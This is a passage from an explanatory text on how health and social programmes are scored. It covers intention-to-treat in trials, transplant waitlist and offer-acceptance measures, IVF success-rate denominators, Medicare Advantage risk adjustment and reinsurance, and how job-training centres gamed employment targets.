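The treatment policy strategy corresponds to intention-to-treat. ICH concedes part of the objection by accepting that this strategy may not always address the most useful question. But that doesn't justify simply dropping the patients who stop treatment. The patients who can tolerate a drug are a different group from those who stayed in the trial, and estimating the drug's effect on those who can tolerate it requires further assumptions that the trialists have to defend. ICH is also sceptical of asking how patients who stopped because of side effects would have fared if they had continued, since being unable to tolerate a drug is itself a poor result. However, the treatment policy strategy cannot supply a pain score for a patient who has died.

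Choosing the question in advance also makes it harder to switch later to one with a more flattering answer. The practice is not yet universal. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that the experts who updated CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, did not reach consensus on including estimands in it.

The dilution objection is weaker when the aim is to score a provider. Deaths among patients waiting for treatment are useful evidence of a hospital's overall performance, even though they are weak evidence of its surgeons' skill. However, some delays are outside the hospital's control.

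### Survival from the waiting list

Organ transplantation shows how much a comparison can depend on when patients start being counted. A transplant centre evaluates patients, puts some of them on the national waiting list and transplants some of those. Suppose two centres each list 100 people. The first transplants 80, of whom 72 are alive a year later, along with 10 of the 20 who did not get an organ. The second transplants 50, of whom 46 are alive a year later, along with 20 of the other 50. The second centre has the better survival after transplant, at 92% against 90%, but only 66 of its 100 listed patients are alive, compared with 82 at the first.

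Kwong, Flores and colleagues (2020), in *Center variation in intention to treat survival among patients listed*, applied this kind of count to 66,428 adult listings for liver transplants at 113 American centres between 2010 and 2016. They measured one-year survival from listing, whether or not the patient had a transplant. The median centre's survival rate was 79.8% on this measure and 90.0% when measured from transplant. Among candidates with severe liver disease at listing, the figures were 65.2% and 87.5%.

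The higher figure leaves out everyone who died waiting, including people whom a centre passed over or removed from the list as too sick. It also leaves out the dangerous period before surgery, which recipients had to survive to be counted. Centres are not entirely to blame for the gap, because there are too few livers. Still, centres with higher mortality after listing tended to do fewer transplants, and differences between centres remained after Kwong and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex, severity of disease and social circumstances.

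A measure for lung transplants uses the same starting point with a longer follow-up. In *Association of pretransplant and posttransplant program ratings with candidate mortality after listing*, Wey, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) followed 6,998 lung candidates listed between 2011 and 2014 until the end of 2016. They kept candidates in the count after a transplant or removal from the list. Mortality was lowest at centres that transplanted at an average rate and higher at both slow and fast ones, whereas among liver candidates, faster centres generally had lower mortality. The shortage of lungs was less severe than that of livers, so a lung patient may sometimes have done better to wait for a healthier organ. Fast centres might instead have listed patients with risks missing from the records, though the researchers did not find the associations with other outcomes that such risks could produce.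 In either case, fast centres would score well on the number of transplants, but they would score well on survival from listing only if their patients lived longer.

For that reason, Wey, Salkowski and colleagues (2018), in *Program-Specific Survival from Listing*, adjusted for patients' condition when they joined the list but not for whether they later had a transplant. Adjusting for the transplant would have removed the credit a centre earns for providing one. Their measure covered kidney, liver, lung and heart centres.

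The 2018 study found less variation between centres in survival from listing than in survival after transplant, whereas the liver study by Kwong and colleagues found more. The choice of scale explains some of the disagreement. In the liver study, the middle half of centres spanned 7.3 percentage points in survival from listing and 3.9 points in survival after transplant. But measured as a ratio of death rates, which is closer to what the 2018 study compared, the spread was nearly the same, at about 1.4 from listing and 1.5 after transplant. Survival from listing therefore includes more of the deaths that centres might prevent, but it may not distinguish good centres from bad ones any better.

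The 2019 study recommended publishing mortality after listing to inform patients, but described it as unsuitable for regulation because it depends partly on the local supply of organs. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which produces the official statistics, now calculates such a measure. It includes patients who received a transplant, those who moved to another centre and those whom a centre removed from the list as too sick.

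### What American regulators monitor

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, used to use patients' survival a year after transplant to select programmes for review. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021) replaced this with four measures, each a ratio of a programme's results to those expected for similar patients and organs. OPTN reviews a programme if its true ratio is more likely than not to be beyond the threshold.

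| Measure | What it covers | Threshold for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist mortality | Deaths after listing and before any transplant | Above 1.75 |
| Offer acceptance | Organs the programme accepts for its patients | Below 0.30 |
| 90-day graft survival | Failures in the first 90 days after transplant | Above 2.25 |
| One-year graft survival | Failures between day 90 and day 365 | Above 2.25 |

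OPTN phased in the measures, adding offer acceptance in 2023 and waitlist mortality in 2024. Together, the measures cover most of the period that survival from listing would cover, but as separate scores. A programme that keeps a failing graft going from day 89 to day 91 only moves the failure from one measure to another, but it still benefits from delaying a failure past day 365.

The waitlist measure follows the logic of intention-to-treat closely. SRTR keeps counting patients after a programme removes them from the list, so declaring a dying patient too sick for surgery no longer hides the death. It makes exceptions for patients who transfer to another programme and for those who recover, whom it follows for only 60 days. These exceptions depend on accurate records, as do the permitted reasons for leaving a school's graduation cohort.

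The offer acceptance ratio puts pressure on programmes that protect their survival figures by turning down organs. SRTR counts only organs that some programme eventually accepted, and calculates the ratio as (acceptances + 2) / (expected acceptances + 2). A small programme with no acceptances against three expected would therefore score 2/5, or 0.40, and avoid review. One with 10 acceptances against 48 expected would score 12/50, or 0.24.

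In March 2025 OPTN raised the adult threshold for both graft-survival measures from 1.75 to 2.25 so that fewer programmes would face review. *Update Criteria for Post-Transplant Graft Survival Metrics* (Shepherd, 2024) presented the proposal as part of an effort to reach 60,000 transplants in 2026. A looser threshold makes it less risky for a programme to operate on difficult patients, but it also lets more poor results pass without review. *Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview* (Schnellinger and Shepherd, 2025) reports that the criteria had flagged 63 of 731 active programmes by July 2025. Graft survival accounted for 18 of them, offer acceptance for 25 and waitlist mortality for 21, with one programme flagged twice. The committee responsible had further changes to the offer acceptance measure on its agenda that November (OPTN, 2025, minutes). A final rule in the Federal Register revised Medicare's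 payment model for kidney transplant hospitals from July 2026.

### Selection before the list

Once deaths on the waiting list count against a programme, it has a new reason to keep risky patients off the list. Commenters on OPTN's four measures raised this concern before the measures took effect. Risk adjustment reduces the incentive, but only for risks that appear in the formula.

Earlier research cited by Wey and colleagues found that kidney programmes under review for poor results after transplant, the older measure, did fewer transplants and removed candidates from the waiting list at a higher rate than other programmes. This is evidence that programmes responded to that measure by selecting among patients they had already listed, which the waitlist measure now makes less rewarding. The research doesn't show that programmes have become choosier about whom they list, and in 2019 Wey and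 colleagues described referral and listing practices as largely unknown.

National data that begin at listing cannot settle the question, because they omit patients whom programmes turn away at evaluation. In 2024 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, ordered the network to start collecting data from referral onward. According to HRSA (2024), the data would show who is referred and by whom, who is evaluated and who is listed. Investigators could then check whether programmes under pressure list fewer of the sick patients sent to them.

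Counting from referral would instead give programmes an incentive to discourage referrals. A programme could tell local doctors that it rarely takes certain patients, and the doctors would stop referring them. To catch that, a regulator would have to count everyone in the area with organ failure, as researchers sometimes study all heart-attack patients and not just those who had surgery. The earlier the count begins, the fewer people a programme can exclude, but the more its score depends on other doctors and on patients it has never met.

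### Fertility clinics and their denominators

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) has several stages at which counting could start. A woman takes drugs to stimulate her ovaries, doctors collect eggs, the laboratory fertilises them, and doctors transfer an embryo to the womb. Treatment can fail at any stage.

Suppose 100 women start a cycle of IVF. Doctors collect eggs from 90, have an embryo to transfer for 70, and 28 give birth. The clinic can truthfully report a success rate of 28% per cycle started, 31% per egg collection or 40% per embryo transfer. If it then cancels the 20 least promising transfers, each with a 10% chance of success, it should expect two fewer births. Its rate per transfer would rise to 52%, while its rate per cycle started would fall to 26%.

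A rate per intended egg retrieval prevents this kind of selection. It counts every cycle a clinic begins with the aim of collecting eggs, even if the clinic cancels the cycle before collection. It can also include a birth from any embryo the retrieval produced, even one frozen for later use, so freezing embryos doesn't look like failure. The regulator needs to set a time limit on these transfers, and births from later ones aren't counted.

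Rates per transfer still help a patient who already has an embryo to judge the next step, and a rate per embryo transferred discourages clinics from transferring two at once, a practice that makes a risky twin pregnancy more likely. But someone choosing a clinic before treatment needs to know the chance of having a baby, measured from the start of treatment. Even the rate per intended retrieval doesn't protect women whom the clinic turns away at the first consultation for their age or previous failures, because the clinic, like a transplant programme, controls the event that starts the count.

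### Missing outcomes

A provider or investigator can follow the rule for assigning people to groups and still defeat its purpose by losing track of them. Suppose the 20 frail people who stop taking the useless drug in the trial also stop attending, and nobody learns what happened to them. If the investigators analyse only the people with known outcomes, the death rate in the drug group is again 10%. The true rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all 20 survived, to 28%, if they all died. The placebo group's 20% lies inside that range, so the investigators cannot tell whether the drug helps or harms.

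Trialists sometimes call an analysis intention-to-treat even when it excludes some participants. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* found that, in a 2008 sample of trials from leading medical journals, 22% of those using the label had excluded participants who did not receive their assigned treatment. An earlier review found that 13% had done so in 1999, though chance could explain the increase. Other trialists report a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, a term with no settled definition. Chalmers and colleagues cite research linking that term to industry funding and conflicts of interest, and other research finding that trials that departed from the standard analysis tended to report larger benefits.

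Investigators can make assumptions about missing outcomes, but the choice of assumption may decide the result. A critic of a malaria trial objected in *Pre-referral rectal artesunate in severe malaria* that the investigators had assumed that all eight patients lost to follow-up recovered. American schools must count students whose departures are undocumented as failures, but the usual advice for trials is to state one plausible assumption for the main analysis and then test how far the conclusion depends on it.

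Tracing missing participants is better than guessing their outcomes, though it can take a lot of work. The Medical Research Council's trial of a tuberculosis vaccine used letters, home visits and mobile X-ray units to reach 94% of its 56,000 participants within the first 18 months, with almost the same share in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Deaths are the easiest outcome to recover, because investigators can look them up in a national register years later without the provider's help. They cannot recover pain or satisfaction this way, because somebody has to ask the patient at the time.

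## The case for adjusting to the people actually served

A fixed list and intention-to-treat both require tracking people, which is difficult in health insurance because people may change insurer every year and policymakers want them to be able to. Risk adjustment needs no fixed list. A regulator collects data only on the people each provider serves and compares their results or costs with those expected for similar people. Newcomers count as soon as they arrive, and when people switch providers, their expected result or payment moves with them.

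Even when its list is fixed, a clinic would prefer one with fewer hard cases. Accurate risk adjustment removes that preference and lets the clinic specialise in hard cases without ruining its score or its finances.

### Observed and expected results

One form of risk adjustment divides a provider's observed successes by the number that its peers would expect with the same patients. Suppose that other clinics succeed with 85% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. The clinic in the running example, which succeeds with 90% and 40%, would score as follows:

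| Patients treated | Successes | Expected successes | Plain average | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 80 | 76 | 80% | 1.053 |
| 80 easy (hard cases refused) | 72 | 68 | 90% | 1.059 |
| 60 easy, 40 hard | 70 | 67 | 70% | 1.045 |

Refusing the hard cases raises the plain average by ten percentage points but raises the ratio only slightly. The ratio rises because the clinic does better than its peers with easy cases and only as well as them with hard ones. The number of successes above expectation would be four whether or not the clinic refused the hard cases.

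The incentive now depends on how the clinic compares with its peers. If it succeeded with 45% of hard cases, treating everyone would give it a ratio of 1.066, and refusing the hard cases would lower its score. At a 30% success rate, the ratio for treating everyone would be 1.026, and the clinic could raise it by refusing them. Refusal helps these patients if they go to a better clinic. But if they go untreated, only 20% of them succeed instead of 30%, and the clinic's score still rises because the ratio leaves out people it turns away.

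The ratio also uses peers' results as its standard. If every clinic treats hard cases badly, the expected rate is low, and a clinic that treats them just as badly looks normal.

### Paying insurers by expected cost

The other form of risk adjustment changes what a provider is paid. About half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, have chosen a private plan under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the plan a fixed monthly sum for each member, and the plan bears the cost of care. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011), in *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, give the basic formula:

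payment for a member = member's risk score × local benchmark

The benchmark starts from the area's average cost in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Since 2006, plans have also submitted bids. A plan that bids below the benchmark receives its bid, adjusted for risk, plus 50% to 70% of the difference, which it must spend on extra benefits or lower charges for members.

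Until 2000 the risk score depended only on traits such as age, sex and eligibility for Medicaid. *Risk Adjustment and Medicare* (Newhouse, Buntin and Chapman, 1999) points out that a plan therefore received the same payment for a 70-year-old woman with colon cancer as for one with no chronic illness. It cites a study of more than 40,000 people who joined private plans between 1989 and 1994. In the six months before joining, they cost 63% as much as the average Medicare patient. People who left the plans cost 160% of the average in the six months after they returned to traditional Medicare. Adjusting for the traits in the formula barely changed the 63% figure and lowered the 160% figure only to 142%.

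### From diagnoses to next year's payment

Medicare's current formula uses hierarchical condition categories, which group diagnoses by illness and expected cost. *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains the calculation.

CMS's risk adjustment starts with the diagnoses that doctors and hospitals record during a year. Each diagnosis must come from a face-to-face visit and appear in the patient's medical record. CMS sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 condition categories, of which only 115 affect payment. It leaves out minor and temporary conditions, as well as some, such as osteoarthritis, that doctors diagnose or treat with wide discretion. When a patient has several categories that describe the same disease at different levels of severity, only the most severe counts, but unrelated diseases each count separately.

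CMS then estimates how much each category adds to the following year's spending. It runs regressions on people in traditional Medicare, using their diagnoses from 2018 and their costs from 2019, with separate regressions for groups whose spending patterns differ, such as people in nursing homes. CMS divides each estimated cost by average predicted spending ($10,403) to get a weight, then adds up a person's weights to get their risk score. A score of 1.0 means average expected spending.

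CMS gives the example of a 74-year-old man who lives at home and has full Medicaid benefits as well as Medicare:

| Item | Weight | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.626 | $6,512 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.186 | $1,938 |
| Heart failure | 0.406 | $4,220 |
| Heart attack | 0.493 | $5,128 |
| Extra cost of diabetes and heart failure together | 0.183 | $1,905 |
| **Total** | **1.894** | **$19,703** |

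He also has unstable angina, which adds nothing because a heart attack is a more severe form of the same disease. His cough, bruised hand and sprained wrist don't count either. A plan with a base rate of $1,000 a month would receive about $1,894 a month for him the following year.

CMS revises the categories and weights from time to time. In April 2026 it delayed its latest planned changes, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026), and it will keep using the 2024 model in 2027.

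### How well the formula predicts costs

Each generation of the formula has explained more of the variation in spending between individuals:

| Formula | Payment years | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits only | Before 2000 | 0.8% |
| Most serious hospital diagnosis added | 2000–2003 | 5.5% |
| Condition categories, 2004 version | 2004–2006 | 9.8% |
| 2014 version | 2014–2016 | 11.9% |
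| 2020 version | 2020–2024 | 9.9% to 13.2%, by group |
| 2024 version | From 2024 | 11.6% to 18.9%, by group |

These figures come from CMS. Brown and colleagues give 6.2% for the formula that added hospital diagnoses. That formula determined only a tenth of the risk score while it was in use. It also penalised good care, because a plan that kept its members out of hospital appeared to have healthier members and so received less money. The samples differ between versions, so small changes between rows mean little.

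Even the best figure looks low partly because much of the variation in medical spending is luck. An insurer cannot know who will be hit by a drunk driver next year, so it has no reason to avoid that person. Newhouse and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in annual spending an insurer could predict from a person's past spending. Lasting differences between people account for 15% to 20%, and recent ups and downs for another 3 to 5 percentage points. They treat the resulting 20% to 25% as a lower bound, since an insurer may also know about a pregnancy or a new cancer diagnosis that has not yet cost anything. By this standard, the 2004 formula captured at most about half of what insurers could predict.

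CMS prefers to judge the formula by whether predicted and actual costs match for large groups, such as people with a given disease. They generally match, but this is a weak test for diseases in the formula, because ordinary regression makes the average payment equal the average cost for any group with its own term (van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues, 2016, *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression*).

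A harder test is to sort people by past spending, which is not in the formula. Newhouse and colleagues report an early estimate of this kind, which assumed plans would spend as much on each person as traditional Medicare did. Average spending was $3,800.

| People sorted by spending in 1991 | Plan's result in 1992, demographic formula | Plan's result in 1992, condition categories |
|---|---|---|
| Costliest fifth | Loss of $4,425 each | Loss of $1,311 each |
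| Cheapest fifth | Profit of $2,134 each | Profit of $424 each |

The gain from enrolling someone from the cheapest fifth instead of someone from the most expensive fifth fell from $6,559 to $1,735. This is strong evidence that the categories weaken the incentive to select, but $1,735 was still nearly half of average spending. Selection also costs money, for example in marketing, so an insurer may stop selecting once the profit is small enough. Newhouse and colleagues said that nobody knew how small the profit had to be. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reported in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025) that selection on traits missing from the formula and more intensive recording of diagnoses both still make payments too high.

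### Weights for prediction or for incentives

Panturu, van Kleef and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for the Design of Risk-Adjustment Models*, divide the task into choosing which traits to adjust for and how much weight to give each. CMS sets the weights so that each trait raises the payment by the cost it predicts. Glazer and McGuire (2000), in *Optimal risk adjustment of health insurance premiums*, argue that a regulator should instead choose the weights that give insurers the right incentives, even if those weights predict costs less well.

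Their argument concerns insurers that must accept every applicant but can still discourage ill people by offering poor care for their illnesses, for example by covering few cancer specialists. Suppose half of an insurer's potential members are healthy and cost $4,000 a year each, while the other half are chronically ill and cost $10,000 each. The records are imperfect, so a relevant diagnosis appears for 80% of the ill people and 20% of the healthy ones.

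| | Payment with diagnosis | Payment without | Average payment per ill person | Average payment per healthy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set by prediction | $8,800 | $5,200 | $8,080 | $5,920 |
| Weights set for incentives | $12,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

With predictive weights, the payments equal the average costs of people with and without the diagnosis. But the insurer loses $1,920 on the average ill person, because some ill people have no diagnosis on record and some healthy people do. This gives it a reason to make its care for chronic illness unattractive. Widening the gap between the two payments removes that reason without changing the regulator's total spending.

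The exaggerated weights make selection more profitable if the insurer can pick out individuals. A healthy person with the diagnosis now brings a profit of $8,000, compared with $4,800 under predictive weights, and an ill person without it brings an equally large loss. Recording the diagnosis is also worth $10,000 instead of $3,600, which increases the incentive to record it too often. The case for these weights is therefore strongest where insurers cannot choose individuals or easily influence the records. As a compromise, Glazer and McGuire (2002) proposed using the weights that predict costs best among those that also lead plans to offer efficient quality. Brown and colleagues noted in 2011 that purely predictive formulas were still by far the most common.

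Van Kleef and colleagues tested a similar compromise on data covering 16.5 million people in the Netherlands. Dutch insurers were losing about €1,200 a year on each person who had used home care in the previous year, and about €900 on each who had used physiotherapy. The government could have added these services to the formula, but insurers would then have earned more by providing them unnecessarily. The researchers instead constrained the regression to raise payments for traits already in the formula that are common among these patients. This reduced the losses on home care and physiotherapy patients but made payments less accurate for some other groups. The change could be worthwhile under the researchers' assumptions, but that depends on which groups insurers can target and how much weight the regulator gives to each error.

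Designers of the formula must also decide whose costs it should predict. Medicare estimates its weights from people who chose not to join the private plans, a limitation that Glazer, McGuire and Shi discuss in *Risk Adjustment of Health Plan Payments to Correct Inefficient Plan Choice*. Private plans may treat the same illness differently. In a large American experiment that Newhouse and colleagues describe, people randomly assigned to one kind of managed plan had 40% fewer hospital admissions than a similar group with conventional insurance. If such savings are larger for some illnesses than for others, weights from traditional Medicare will make some patients more profitable than others, even if they predict costs in traditional Medicare perfectly. CMS is studying whether it can use the plans' own data instead.

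### Fit, power and balance

A payment system that matches costs more closely gives insurers less reason to select enrollees, but it may also give them less reason to control costs. *Tradeoffs in the Design of Health Plan Payment Systems* (Geruso and McGuire, 2014) proposes three measures for judging this trade-off.

Fit is the share of the variation in costs that payments account for:

fit = 1 − [sum of (cost − payment)² ÷ sum of (cost − average cost)²]

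Power is the share of an extra dollar of cost that the insurer bears:

power = 1 − average increase in payment per extra dollar of cost

A system has balance if its power is the same for every kind of care. Without balance, an insurer has a reason to favour the services for which it recovers most of the cost.

If the government pays every insurer the average cost per person, fit is 0 and power is 1. If it reimburses actual costs in full, fit is 1 and power is 0. A useful benchmark is a mix of the two, with weight r on average cost and 1 − r on actual cost, which has power r and fit 1 − r². Basing 10% of the payment on actual costs therefore raises fit from 0 to 0.19 but lowers power only from 1 to 0.9.

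Risk adjustment can reduce power even as it improves fit. It pays for a person's illnesses and not for their treatment, but insurers learn of illnesses through visits and hospital stays, which cost money. Geruso and McGuire measured this effect using insurance claims for two million working-age Americans. They deleted 10% of hospital stays or outpatient visits at random, then calculated how far payments fell compared with costs. They were studying the insurance marketplaces created under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, whose formula uses diagnoses from the current year, while Medicare's uses those from the year before.

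| Payment system | Fit | Power for hospital care | Power for outpatient care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's diagnoses | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Current year's diagnoses | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Reinsurance alone | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Current year's diagnoses and reinsurance | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Using the current year's diagnoses greatly improved fit, but insurers recovered 38 cents of each dollar they spent on hospital care. The system was also badly unbalanced, returning 88 cents of each dollar spent on outpatient care for respiratory illness but 9 cents of each dollar spent on hospital care for muscle, bone and joint conditions. These figures describe insurers' incentives, not how insurers respond to them.

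Maximum power isn't necessarily best either. An insurer that receives nothing for providing more care may provide too little, as Newhouse and colleagues warn.

### Reinsurance as a partial substitute

Reinsurance reimburses an insurer for part of the cost of its most expensive patients. The scheme that Geruso and McGuire studied, which the marketplaces used temporarily, covered 80% of a person's costs between $60,000 and $250,000 a year. Reinsurance alone had better fit, power and balance than the marketplaces' risk adjustment. Regulators planned to keep risk adjustment and drop reinsurance. Geruso and McGuire concluded that the reverse would be better on these measures, but they wanted more evidence before any radical change.

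Reinsurance achieves good fit because a few people account for most of the variation in spending. In the study, the costliest 1% accounted for 28% of spending but 85% of its variance. Reinsurance also leaves power high because most people never reach the threshold, so the insurer bears the full cost of their care.

The comparison probably overstates how well reinsurance prevents selection. Much of what reinsurance covers is bad luck, which insurers cannot foresee and so cannot avoid. Meanwhile, someone with a chronic illness who costs $15,000 every year never reaches the threshold, and an insurer paid only the average would lose money on that person indefinitely. Geruso and McGuire themselves question whether fit captures every incentive to select, and *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* criticises using such statistics for this purpose. Reinsurance is therefore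 better suited to rare, very expensive cases than to lasting differences in cost between people.

Newhouse and colleagues preferred to base part of every payment on the care a person used. They also discussed letting plans name in advance a small share of patients they expected to have high costs, whose costs the government would partly or fully cover. Either arrangement would make ill people less unprofitable without a better formula, but would weaken the insurer's reason to control costs.

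### The weakened reward for prevention

Risk adjustment can take away the reward for making people healthier. Suppose the clinic treats an underlying illness, raising the patient's chance of success from 40% to 90%. If the health authority then reclassifies the patient from a hard case to an easy one, the expected rate also rises, from 40% to 85%, and the clinic gets credit for only 5 points of the 50-point improvement.

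The authority can avoid this by fixing each patient's risk at the first visit, much as measures of survival from the transplant waiting list adjust for patients' condition when they joined the list. This is harder for an insurer whose members stay for years, because payments based on members' health when they enrolled would no longer match their costs.

Eggleston, Ellis and Lu (2009), in *Risk Adjustment, Innovation and Prevention*, analyse the problem with a model in which members are either low-risk or high-risk. An insurer can spend money on attracting low-risk people or on preventing its members from becoming high-risk. Its extra profit on a low-risk member is:

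share of costs the insurer bears × (1 − accuracy of risk adjustment) × difference in cost between high-risk and low-risk members

If a low-risk member costs $6,000 less than a high-risk one and the insurer bears all costs, the insurer gains $6,000 from each additional low-risk member when there is no risk adjustment. It gains $1,200 if the adjustment has an accuracy of 0.8, and nothing if the adjustment is perfect. The gain is the same whether the insurer attracted a healthy person or kept an existing member healthy, so a formula that removes the reward for selection also removes the reward for prevention. Even without risk adjustment, the reward for prevention is incomplete, because members may leave and another insurer then benefits from their better health. The model doesn't measure how much of the reward for prevention is lost in practice.

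Eggleston and colleagues propose keeping risk adjustment and adding a bonus for prevention. The regulator would measure how many of an insurer's low-risk members remained low-risk a year later, counting only people who had stayed with the insurer throughout. It would then compare them with new members, who had spent that year with other insurers. An insurer could earn the bonus by slowing the decline in its existing members' health, but not by attracting healthier people.

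The bonus partly restores a fixed cohort and has one of the same weaknesses. Because it counts only members who stay, an insurer could increase it by encouraging members in poor and worsening health to leave. The comparison also assumes that, without the insurer's efforts, existing members' health would have changed in the same way as new members' health did. People who switch insurers may differ from those who stay, and part of the bonus would then reward that difference rather than prevention.

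## The case for scoring against what would have happened

A plain success rate gives a clinic credit for patients who would have recovered without treatment. Risk adjustment doesn't fully solve this, because it only compares the clinic with its peers. A counterfactual baseline credits a provider only with the difference between how the people it served fared and how they would have fared without it.

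Scoring against what would have happened removes the incentive to choose easy cases. In the running example, treatment adds 20 percentage points to everyone's chance of success, so an easy patient and a hard one each add a fifth of a success to the clinic's score. Someone who was certain to recover without treatment adds nothing. The baseline is also fairer than a fixed list to clinics in difficult areas, because a clinic with more hard cases no longer scores below an equally good one with fewer.

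A counterfactual score still needs a rule about whom to count. If the clinic treats all 100 people, 80 succeed instead of 60, a gain of 20 successes. If it refuses the 20 hard cases, 72 of the other 80 succeed instead of 56, a gain of 16. The average gain is 20 points per patient either way, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss the four lost successes. If easy cases instead gained 25 points and hard cases 15, refusing the hard cases would even raise the average gain, from 23 points to 25, while cutting the total from 23 successes to 20.

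Total gain is the better score because it rises whenever the clinic treats someone who benefits. It gives the clinic the same incentives as a fixed list, since the two scores differ only by the 60 people who would succeed anyway, and nobody has to track the people it turned away. But total gain favours large providers and ignores costs. The job-training model of Heckman and colleagues subtracts costs and counts each trainee's gains over a lifetime:

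value of training one person = Σ (Y¹ₐ − Y⁰ₐ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵃ − c

Here a is the number of years since training, r is the discount rate for future earnings and c is the cost of the training.

Scoring this way is difficult because nobody can observe what a trained person would have earned without training (Y⁰), and it is unclear what Y⁰ would even mean for a child born through fertility treatment. American lawmakers wanted to reward job-training centres for the difference they made, but the officials who ran the scheme measured only outcomes after training (Y¹).

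### The Job Training Partnership Act

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid for classroom courses, subsidised on-the-job training and help with job searches, mainly for people on low incomes. More than 620 local centres ran the programme, with wide freedom over whom to admit and what to offer them. The act required the Department of Labor to judge centres by their return on investment in human capital, the skills that raise earnings. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the department used short-run results instead. The most important was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. Centres that met their targets received bonuses that in 1987 averaged 7% of a centre's budget and in one case reached 57%.

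The department set each centre's target by starting from a level that three-quarters of centres had exceeded in the previous two years, then adjusting it for local conditions and the kinds of people enrolled. In an example from Heckman and colleagues, 35.0% of a centre's trainees receive welfare, compared with 29.8% nationally. Each extra percentage point had lowered the employment rate by 0.276 points in the past, so the centre's target falls by 1.4 points.

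The department hoped that the gap between a centre's result and its target would show what the centre had contributed. But the risk-adjusted target reflected how similar people fared after training at other centres, not how they would have fared without training. The formula also left out people's employment histories, partly to keep it simple and cheap. A centre could therefore do well by enrolling people whose prospects were better than the formula implied, including people who already had jobs. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, Courty and Marschke found that between a quarter and a third were employed when they started. Many still had the same job when they left training, and the centre could count each one as a success.

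Because the score was an average, a centre that cared only about its score would have enrolled only its most promising applicant and left the rest of its budget unspent. Some states tried to counter this. In 1988, nine of the 16 states that Heckman and colleagues examined paid centres for enrolling groups such as high-school dropouts, and Mississippi rewarded centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

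### Choosing when people leave

Centres could also choose when to record a trainee's departure. The previous federal programme had used similar measures, without bonuses, and set no deadline for closing a case. The department found that some trainees remained officially enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with the programme. A centre did not have to report an unemployed trainee as a failure until the trainee officially left. Under the new act, centres had to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

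Centres then timed case closures within the 90 days to improve their results. They typically closed a case at once if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise they waited until the day the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. According to Heckman and colleagues, this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without anyone being better trained.

The timing also left each centre with a stock of unemployed former trainees at the end of the year, whom it could count in that year or the next. Suppose a centre's target is for 60% of closed cases to be people with jobs. It has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with jobs, and has 20 unemployed people left to count. It can close ten of those cases now, which lowers its rate to exactly 60%, and hold the other ten until next year. If only 55 of the 100 had jobs, the centre would miss its target anyway, so it would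 do best to close all 20 now and keep them out of next year's rate. If 80 had jobs, it could close all 20 and still meet the target. Real centres behaved in broadly this way. They closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when they were far above or far below the target than when they were close to it.

Manipulating the dates may have harmed trainees as well as distorting the figures. Centres that manipulated dates the most produced the smallest earnings gains, and people trained in June, the last month of the programme's year, gained less than others. Courty and Marschke conclude that manipulating dates took staff time away from training. Badly run centres may have been more inclined to game their scores, but that would not explain the smaller gains in June.

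In 1990 the department began replacing these measures with employment and earnings over the three months after a trainee left. When Courty and Marschke surveyed centres, nine of the 11 administrators who answered the question said staff now kept in touch with former trainees throughout this period. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, and staff pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. One centre telephoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. All the administrators said contact stopped after the third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but its timing suggests the centres were largely working towards the measurement date.

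The department also dropped a measure of cost per job because it believed the measure was discouraging longer courses. Centres responded by offering more vocational classes, as the department had hoped. But research summarised by Heckman and colleagues found that these classes raised earnings the least of the main kinds of training, so dropping the measure offset the benefit of the longer follow-up.

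In 2000 the Workforce Investment Act replaced the programme and extended the follow-up to six months. Centres then had a new way to choose when people entered the count. Some left people off the official register if they seemed unlikely to find or keep a job, including laid-off workers whose old wages would be hard to match. Courty and Marschke suggest checking each trainee's employment on a random date within a long window, so that staff cannot prepare for it. This would make exit dates harder to exploit, but it would not affect whom centres admit.

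### When choosing by score does harm

To analyse admissions, Heckman and colleagues suppose that a centre wins a bonus if its trainees' average earnings soon after training reach a threshold τ:

(1/N) × Σ Y¹₁ ≥ τ

Cream skimming, in the sense of choosing people to raise the score, then means choosing them by Y¹₁, their earnings just after training, instead of by their long-run gain. How much harm the practice does depends on how people's gains are related to what they would earn without training:

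| Gains from training | Effect of choosing people by short-run earnings |
|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Total gain is unchanged, but the worst-off lose their places |
| Unrelated to earnings without training | Total gain falls, because some people with large gains lose their places to people with good prospects |
| Larger for people with good prospects | Total gain falls little or not at all |
| Larger for people with poor prospects | Total gain falls most |

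Someone who goes on to a two-year course after the programme will earn little in the months when the centre is scored, even if the eventual gain is large. In the model, even a centre that cares only about long-run gains may choose people by their short-run earnings in a lean year, to win a bonus that it can spend on the next year's trainees.

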